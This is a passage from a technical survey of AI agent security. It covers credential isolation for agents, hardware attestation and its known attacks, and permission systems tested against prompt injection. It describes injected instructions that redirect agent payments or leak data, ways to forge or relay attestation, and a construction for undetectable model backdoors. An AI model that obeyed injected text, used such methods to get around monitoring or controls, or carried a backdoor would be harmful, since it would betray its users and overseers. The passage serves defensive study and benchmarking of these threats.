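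Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* welcomed the new rules before their release but pointed out that agent identity, delegation, audit and authorisation of each request remained outside the specification. MCP's maintainers acknowledge part of this gap in their roadmap. MCP's current process relies on a person to approve access in a browser, which does not suit an agent running in the cloud while its user is away. The maintainers plan to address this with workload identities and token exchange.

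The Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* lets a company's central team, rather than individual employees, decide what access to grant. The employee logs in once to the company's identity provider, which applies the company's policy and issues a signed statement. The harness exchanges that statement for an MCP token without showing another consent page. Carleton (2026) announced in June 2026 that this optional extension was stable. An administrator can set careful limits in one place, but an overly generous policy gives every employee it covers too much access.

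### Credentials outside the agent's environment

Agents often write code and run it immediately. If credentials are in the same environment, a prompt injection only has to make the model read them. Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, its service for running agents on long tasks, had this weakness because it put the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote in one container. An attacker who obtained the credentials could have started new sessions without the original restrictions.

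Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the replacement, which went into public beta in April 2026. The harness runs outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model's code runs. OAuth tokens for MCP tools stay in a separate vault. A tool call takes this route:

1. The model requests a tool, and the call goes to a proxy with a token for the current session.
2. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault.
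3. The proxy calls the outside service with that credential and returns the result.

Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the service's credential. The session token is still worth protecting, because anyone who can copy it and reach the proxy may be able to make the same calls.

Access to code repositories works differently. While setting up the sandbox, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the code and configures Git, the version-control program, to send and receive changes. According to Anthropic, the agent never handles the token. Git often stores such tokens in a file that other local programs can read, so the protection depends on keeping the real token out of that file. Anthropic does not explain how it does this.

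Anthropic considered issuing tokens with fewer permissions but did not want to rely on that alone, because it would have had to assume that Claude could do little harm with a limited token. That is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox, but limiting their permissions still matters because the proxy, like the wallet in Subramanian and Sengupta's design, will make any call that its credentials allow. VentureBeat wrote that an injection cannot reach the vault but can still influence the agent's reasoning.

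A product may protect some credentials better than others. VentureBeat reported that NemoClaw, Nvidia's agent system, kept the keys for calling models outside the sandbox but placed tokens for Slack, Discord and Telegram inside it. Code in that sandbox could therefore read the messaging tokens, although NemoClaw's network rules would restrict where it could send them.

Managed Agents has the opposite weakness, because its sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default. The security firm Pluto tested the service and confirmed that credentials from the vault never entered the sandbox. But a misled agent could still use the proxy to fetch confidential records and send them to an attacker without seeing the credentials. Pluto found that the network restrictions worked well once a customer turned them on.

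Companies can also add credentials at the edge of a sandbox's network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how a firewall from the cloud company Vercel inserts credentials into outgoing requests. This protects them from being copied in the same way as the vault does, and the firewall's rules determine which requests can use them.

### Proposals, drafts and guidance

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a research design that extends OAuth to make delegation to agents more explicit. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated. In October 2025, a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, concluded that existing standards could handle simple agents within one organisation, but that delegation through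 chains of agents and across organisations remained unsolved.

NIST has not yet issued a standard for agent identity. Booth and colleagues' concept paper asks for advice on a possible demonstration project, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The paper considers SPIFFE, OAuth, MCP and several other standards. The initial project would focus on companies' own agents, over which they have more control, and would exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

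The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI"). NIST still describes the project as potential. If it goes ahead, NIST plans to build an example system from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

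Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announced a security guide in May, goes further in recommending particular controls. Zero trust means verifying every request and assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) summarises the guide's three levels of protection:

| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
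|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Certificates and mutual TLS | Keys in hardware, and attestation |
| Permissions | Fixed roles that deny access by default | Rules that consider context, and temporary extra rights | A new check at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware-protected computing |

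In its announcement, Anthropic calls the second and third levels Advanced and Optimized, so a company that claims to meet the "Advanced" level should say which set of names it is using. Permanent API keys no longer meet the guide's requirements at any level, even if a company replaces them regularly. Anthropic also warns in the announcement that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

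Anthropic's guide *Zero Trust for AI Agents* suggests asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, argues that the guide's basic recommendation, short-lived bearer tokens, fails this test because a thief can still use a token until it expires. He prefers tokens that require a private key and criticises the guide for omitting DPoP and token exchange. He is developing AAuth, an alternative protocol, so he has an interest in the outcome. His argument about theft is sound, but key-bound tokens also fail the test when the agent itself is misled.

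*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an internet draft from July, has agents publish their own identities and requires a signing key for every credential. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, and submission does not imply endorsement. MCP also relies on drafts, both for OAuth 2.1 and for its preferred method of identifying client programs.

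Hardt's second criticism is that tokens grant very broad permissions, such as permission to use a payment tool. He would prefer a grant to pay a particular payee at most $3,000, once, before Friday. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* similarly proposes issuing credentials for a single task. Limits like these would also reduce the harm a misled agent could do. It could not pay a stranger or spend $30,000, although a forged invoice might still lead it to pay the approved company $3,000 for work nobody had ordered.

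## Hardware attestation: designs, measurements and attacks

Wallets, vaults and token checks run on a machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to get around them. Suppose the owner of M7, the model under test, rents GPUs from a cloud company. An administrator there who can read the serving program's memory can copy the weights without presenting a token. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a hardware-isolated region whose memory the machine's operating system cannot read. Before sending a TEE any secrets, the owner can use remote attestation to check which software it has loaded.

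### From a hash to a key

The owner can store M7's weights on the rented machine in encrypted form and keep the decryption key in a key service elsewhere. The serving program then has to earn the key:

1. As the machine loads the serving program into the TEE, trusted parts of the processor compute a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor records it before the program starts, so the program cannot misreport what it is.
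2. The program creates a temporary key pair inside the TEE and contacts the key service, which replies with a fresh random number to prevent replay.
3. The hardware signs the software's hash together with the random number and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature against the processor manufacturer's certificates and looks for the hash on its list of approved software.
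5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt this message, and it then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The host (the machine's operating system and its administrators) carries all the messages. Without the temporary key, it could pass the challenge to a genuine TEE, return the signed answer as its own and receive the key to the weights. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes relay attacks of this kind and notes that protocols are vulnerable to them if the signed statement includes only a random number and nothing specific to the connection.

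### The processor and the GPU together

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) place a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside a TEE. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that TDX produces a signed report in two stages. The processor first issues the report with a checksum that depends on a secret key in the hardware. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave then verifies the checksum and adds a signature that anyone can check. The untrusted host carries the report from the processor to the enclave, but any change it makes invalidates the checksum.

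A large model also needs GPUs, which have their own memory. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and signs a statement about its firmware and settings. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on keys for an encrypted connection. If the host supplies an ordinary GPU, the signed statement will be missing and the verifier can refuse to continue.

Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU encrypts data in its memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights remain encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026) write in *The Serialized Bridge* that the GPU only blocks access to this memory and does not encrypt it. They rely on an earlier analysis of the design, and their own measurements are consistent with it, as matrix multiplication on the GPU was only 0.2% slower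 in confidential mode. Either design keeps out the host's software, but the difference would matter if an attacker could tap the memory itself.

M7's 1 TB of weights would not fit on one GPU, so the model would need several connected GPUs. Yin and Wang tested NVIDIA's B300 system, where switches connect eight GPUs and the host divides the GPUs among customers. A customer can check the virtual machine and each GPU, but not the host software that configures the switches or the tables that route traffic. The system encrypts traffic between GPUs, which should limit what misrouting could reveal, but the customer still has to trust the host to set up the connections correctly.

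### Attesting how a model was made and tested

The procedure above identifies the software that loaded, but people may also want evidence about the model. PAL\*M, built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, can expose a serving program that secretly passes the test questions to a better model than M7.

PAL\*M runs inside an approved virtual machine. It hashes the inputs to an operation as they enter protected memory, carries out the operation, and hashes the outputs. The hardware then signs these hashes with the name of the operation and a challenge. For a benchmark, the signed statement covers the model, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers), the test questions and the score. If the serving program had used a different model, the model's hash would differ.

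PAL\*M can produce similar statements for preparing a dataset, computing statistics about it, training, fine-tuning, compressing a model, and answering a single prompt or a chat session. The verifier can check confidential data and weights without seeing them, by comparing their hashes with reference values from a party it trusts. It therefore learns only as much about a model as that party knows.

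Training data is harder to attest because it may not fit in protected memory. If it stays on the host's disk, the host can change a record after PAL\*M has hashed the file and before training uses the record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when it reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the records' hashes together:

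MSH = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *dᵢ* is the record at position *i*, *h* is a hash function and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime number. The order in which the program reads the records does not affect the product. If the host returns record 7 when the program asks for record 3, PAL\*M hashes record 7 with the number 3, which changes the product.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the overhead of PAL\*M on a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The baseline already had TDX enabled, so the table shows only what PAL\*M adds. In the training, fine-tuning, benchmark and statistics rows, the data stayed on disk.

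| Operation | Model or data | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Benchmark test (MMLU) | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| One answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
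| Dataset statistics | BookCorpus, a collection of books | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

These increases are larger than the paper's because the paper divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. The abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the chat session's overhead is 11.39% even by the paper's measure.

Hashing takes most of the extra time, and the hardware's signatures take about a second. Hashing Llama's 15 GB took 27 seconds, longer than producing a single answer. At the same speed, hashing M7 would take about half an hour, so an operator would want to hash it once and then serve many answers.

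A computer-checked analysis of the protocol found that a dishonest host cannot forge or replay these statements. The analysis assumes that the hardware works as described, and the threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel leaks, such as those through timing. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters and fitted on one GPU. Training across several machines remains future work.

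### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. In the table, "patched" means they had adapted SGLang, a program for serving models, to confidential mode.

| Workload | Set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 4 GPUs, patched | 1.5% less output |
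| The same | 8 GPUs, patched | 2.8% and 3.6% less in two sessions |
| The same, but 256 tokens out | 8 GPUs, patched | 14.4% less |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 GPU, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% less |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 1 GPU, patched | Under 1% less |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 GPUs | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 GPUs | 24% more time per step |

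Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. One delay comes from encrypting the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of output, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

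The heavy loss with standard SGLang comes instead from copying each new token back to the processor. Normally the program does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode the copying blocks other work and the GPU has to wait. The patch moves the copying to a separate thread. Encrypting traffic between GPUs also adds overhead, which software cannot remove.

Yin and Wang of Phala, a confidential computing software company, found losses on a B300 ranging from 1.1% for a lightly loaded service to 27.6% for one busy model. They attribute the losses to a different mechanism. In their profile, small copies into newly allocated memory accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost, and they ruled out the overhead of sending commands. The two teams used different GPUs and software versions, so both explanations may be right for the systems they tested. Yin and Wang's figures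 are rougher and mostly come from single runs.

They also recovered more than half of the loss for one model by changing one setting. Loading a 59 GiB model took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. For an owner worried about theft of the weights, losing a few per cent of the server's output is a reasonable trade-off. But an operator who turns on confidential mode and changes nothing else could lose a third of it.

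### A leak through software

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure. Other researchers have attacked it, and one attack recovered model weights without physical access.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) studied a small neural network inside Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The attacker controlled the operating system and could send inputs to the network. Some functions in the network run different code depending on the numbers they receive. The operating system cannot read those numbers, but it can observe which areas of memory the program uses. From this, Spielman and colleagues recovered every weight in the first layer of a network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1% using about 20 queries per weight. They recovered deeper layers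 only in part.

The result does not show that anyone could extract a model like M7 this way, because such a model has vastly more weights and does most of its arithmetic on GPUs. However, Spielman and colleagues found functions with a similar weakness in many popular machine learning libraries. Intel generally holds that developers must write sensitive code so that its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Cryptographic programmers have long done this, but neural network libraries have had much less scrutiny.

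### Attacks on the memory bus

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that place a small device between a server's memory and its processor. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported on the first, WireTap, and KU Leuven announced the second, Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third. Schneier (2025) pointed out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the first two worked only with older DDR4 memory. The third was therefore the most serious for current servers.

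| Attack | Result | Access needed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Extracted the key that an SGX server uses for attestation | Physical access, and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Gained access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Brief physical access, and a device costing under €50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Extracted Intel attestation keys from fully updated servers, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Physical access, control of the operating system, and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

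All three attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. SGX on personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server design raised the limit to 1 TB.

A stolen attestation key does far more damage than a leak from one machine. An attacker who wants M7 could buy a server, extract its key at home, and sign a statement containing the hash of the approved serving program, all without entering the building that houses M7. The genuine Intel certificate and approved hash would pass the key service's checks, and the service would send the weights' key to an unprotected program. In a similar attack, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a statement from a GPU in a different computer, while running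 the work outside any TEE.

### What the manufacturers exclude

In response to the first two attacks, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect against tampering or replay. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept the same position on physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because the threat model of SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, excludes physical attacks.

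Buyers can easily miss this exclusion. Asad and Grunseid, for example, list people with physical access among those whom confidential computing keeps out. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap in blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. These networks rely on TEEs because they do not trust the servers' owners.

Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the encryption in existing processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. He proposes checking who manages the machine:

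1. The cloud company reads the unique number of each of its processors from a document that the manufacturer has certified.
2. The company signs a certificate for that number.
3. The key service compares the number in the attestation with the one in the company's certificate, and refuses any machine that does not match.

This check stops an attacker with a server at home, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to that server's processor. It added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

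But M7's owner then has to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, even though the reason for using a TEE was to trust the company less. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software, without physical access, to extract the secret from which each chip derives its attestation key. If somebody used it on a machine belonging to an approved cloud company, they could forge statements carrying an approved processor number, and Sakurai's check would accept them.

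### A hostile model with the right hash

Even with perfect hardware, a hash identifies a model without describing its behaviour. If whoever made the approved list included a model with a backdoor, that model's hash will match. But changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, even if the model behaves the same. The protection the list provides is therefore limited by the tests used to decide which models to approve.

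In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a model can contain a backdoor that those tests would miss. They gave two main constructions. The first works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The attacker adds a component that checks for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input and changes the answer if the signature is valid. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the change, but someone who can read the model might notice the extra component.

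The second construction survives inspection of the weights, though only for certain simple models. One type computes a set of features from each input *x* and classifies the input by the sign of a weighted sum of them. Each feature has this form:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in *gᵢ* from a normal distribution. A malicious one chooses a secret vector *s* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, so *fᵢ*(*x* + *s*) ≈ −*fᵢ*(*x*) for every feature, and the classification flips.

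The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that it is hard to solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Under those assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the malicious numbers from honest ones. The theorem does not cover the large language models inside agents.

PAL\*M's training statements could help against this attack, because the trainer tampers only with random numbers. If approved software generated those numbers inside the TEE, the trainer could not choose them. But a trainer who could supply the numbers from outside would still get a valid statement. Poisoned data would also remain possible, because the hash of a dataset shows which documents the training used but not whether any of them plant a backdoor.

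### Which adversaries attestation stops

Attestation helps most against a dishonest host, which can act as an insider because it has a legitimate place in the protocol and carries everyone's messages. Without physical access or a flaw in the TEE, the host cannot read M7's weights or pass off other software as the serving program, though it can still switch the machine off. An outsider with no approved TEE cannot get the key to the weights, and neither can a thief who has copied only an ordinary login. A thief with a stolen attestation key can get it unless the key service also checks which processor the attestation key belongs to.

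The serving program can require attestation from the testing agent too. If somebody has replaced the agent's harness with a malicious version, the hash will be wrong. A malicious skill that the harness installs later will not change the hash unless the approved software also measures everything it loads afterwards. A prompt injection will not change it either, because the attacker's instructions arrive as data, so a misled agent still passes attestation.

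Attestation helps least against a hostile program that the owner has approved, because the key service gives it the key as intended. The TEE can also make the program harder to monitor, because it hides the program's memory from the host, and NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks. Any monitoring of the model therefore has to be part of the approved software. If the virtual machine's image includes a harness that restricts network access and records every tool call, the hash covers the harness too, so a host that removed its restrictions would not receive the key.

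## Experiments with permission systems around language-model agents

A harness that passes attestation is useful only if its rules stop harmful tool calls. To test these rules, researchers give an agent ordinary office tasks, plant hostile instructions in the data it reads, and count how often the attacker succeeds. They also count how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

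### Two test beds

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four workplaces with made-up data and working tools. The first version pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal there:

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
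| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants to move as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's instruction appears in text that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the current version has more than 900 cases.

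After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated bank or inbox to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too, so a low rate of successful attacks can be a sign of incompetence.

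*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. The test is simpler than AgentDojo because it starts after the agent has fetched the hostile text and checks what the agent does next. A data-theft attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the private data and sends it to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 carried out 24% of the attacks, and 47% when the attacker's instructions included a standard reinforcing phrase.

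### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, started from the assumption that a model which reads hostile text may obey it. Once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should therefore make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They described six ways to build such agents:

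| Pattern | What the design does | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent cannot react to them |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
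| Dual model | A model without tools reads the data, and the planning model handles only variable names | Falsify the value of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before the data arrives | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Act through data that remains |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, extends the code-then-execute pattern by also protecting the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

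1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, a second model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

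CaMeL uses "capabilities" to mean labels on data, not tokens that a requester presents. A policy could use these labels to refuse any payment whose recipient came from an email.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its threat model excludes attacks that aim only to produce misleading text, such as a false summary. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels that leak data through it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's exceptions and flexible types make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a purpose-built language.

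*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES. It keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time, but labels everything the model reads as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. Reading one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy can then block consequential actions, such as sending email to an outside address. To keep the agent useful, FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable if showing it to the model would change the conversation's label. A second model without tools can read the variable and answer in a fixed format. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted document while rejecting free text.

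Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it regardless of what the data contains. Forwarding today's schedule can be such a task, because the agent can pass the schedule along without reading it. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" is data-dependent, because the agent must read the list before it can choose its actions. Hiding every result in variables works only for data-independent tasks. The restricted answers allow FIDES to handle some data-dependent tasks as well.

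With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent loop with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%, and some injections succeeded.

### Checking each call against a policy

Progent does not track data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools, with rules about tool names and arguments, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them during the task. In their example, the user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says:

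1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting there. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, finds that the new policy allows more calls than the old one, so the change needs approval.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, and the change takes effect automatically.
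4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo the share fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. It is hard to tell which updates to approve, because the legitimate expansion in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both come from an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that policy updates rely on a language model to filter out hostile instructions. The solver removes much of this dependence if a careful person reviews expansions, but none of it if the system approves them automatically.

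AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. For a calendar, the developer supplies a function that translates each call into the permissions it needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and blocks the call if any remain. In a flight-booking demonstration, permission to read the calendar for June 2026 did not let the agent read July or create an event on 29 June. The same permissions applied when the agent used a web browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw it.

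Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and did not measure attack rates, so their demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would protect a busy user. They consider the need to maintain the translations the mechanism's main practical limitation. Web pages change, and anything on a page that the configuration does not mention stays visible.

### A token for every call

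In *AgentCap*, the agent must obtain a new capability token each time it wants to use a tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built it as a layer around MCP. The model proposes a call and states its purpose, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a separate gateway checks the token before passing on the call. Their banking policy has this rule for sending money:

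| Part of the rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write to the account's transfers |
| Permitted purposes | Pay a bill, send a payment |
| Minimum trust score | 0.8 |
| Required first | A valid token for checking the balance |
| Lifetime and call budget | 30 seconds, one call |
| Exclusion group | Financial writes |
| Protected argument | The recipient |

Suppose that the user asks the agent to pay the rent and gives the landlord's account number. The agent has a valid token for checking the balance and proposes the payment. The policy engine checks that the agent is not suspended, that the tool is in its catalogue, and that the recipient has an acceptable origin. It then checks the stated purpose, the trust score, the balance token and any forbidden combination of permissions. If all seven checks pass, it signs a token with these fields:

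| Field | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier, *j* | A unique identifier |
| Agent, *u* | The banking agent |
| Action, *a* | Write |
| Resource, *r* | The account's transfers |
| Declared purpose, *i* | Send a payment |
| Session, *s* | The current session |
| Trust score at issue, *θ* | 0.8 |
| Time of issue, *q* | 14:00:00 |
| Expiry, *e* | 14:00:30 |
| Call budget, *b* | 1 |
| Prerequisites, *P* | Checking the balance |
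| Exclusion groups, *G* | Financial writes |
| Audit record, *ρ* | A reference to the logged decision |

If a transaction description contains an instruction to pay someone else, the model may propose that payment with an acceptable purpose. The policy engine blocks it because the new account number appears only in text labelled untrusted. It would accept the number if it also appeared in the user's request.

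The rule protects only the recipient, so an injection that changed the rent from $1,000 to $10,000 would pass unless the policy also protected the amount.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. With *d* for the number of further delegations allowed and a prime for the new token, the new token must satisfy:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The worker therefore gets the same action and resource, with no larger budget and no later expiry. The chain must end because *d* decreases at every step. In the banking policy, a supervisor can start a chain of at most three delegations. As with signed chains, enforcing a total limit across several workers would require a shared count.

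Each refusal multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. From the default score of 0.8, three refusals bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27, and below 0.3 the agent loses all its permissions. This catches an agent that probes for gaps, but it also lets attackers block legitimate actions. After one refusal the score is too low for the banking rule, so an injection that fails to steal the rent money might still prevent the agent from paying the rent. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal actions to reach 0.8 again.

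Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran all 949 attacked cases in a recent version of AgentDojo and all 1,054 in InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, unprotected | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
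| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

Task completion under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the unprotected agents' rate. Without any attack, the loss on AgentDojo was larger, at 7.2 points with GPT-5.4.

AgentCap was only partly responsible for the zero successful attacks with GPT-5.4. On each benchmark, the same policies let some attacks through when the model was GPT-4o. Some of these attacks aimed only for a misleading reply, which a check on tools cannot stop. Others succeeded because the policy had left an argument unprotected or a data field unlabelled. The same gaps existed when GPT-5.4 ran these cases, so the model's own behaviour must have helped.

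Each result comes from a single run, so the results don't show how much the figures would vary between runs. The researchers wrote the policies by hand, using the benchmark's tool definitions and descriptions of its user tasks. They followed good practice by freezing the policies before the test and including no rules aimed at particular attacks. But a company that deploys an assistant would have to write its policies without a list of everything its employees will ask for.

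### Following data to the point of action

PACE also decides just before each call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use the example of a third-party skill that sends email to explain why reviewing a tool beforehand is not enough. The skill's code always sends whatever text the model supplies, and written instructions tell the model what to supply. A harmless version and one whose instructions tell the model to include a password can therefore have identical code. A reviewer whose evidence looks the same for both cannot safely exempt either from later checks.

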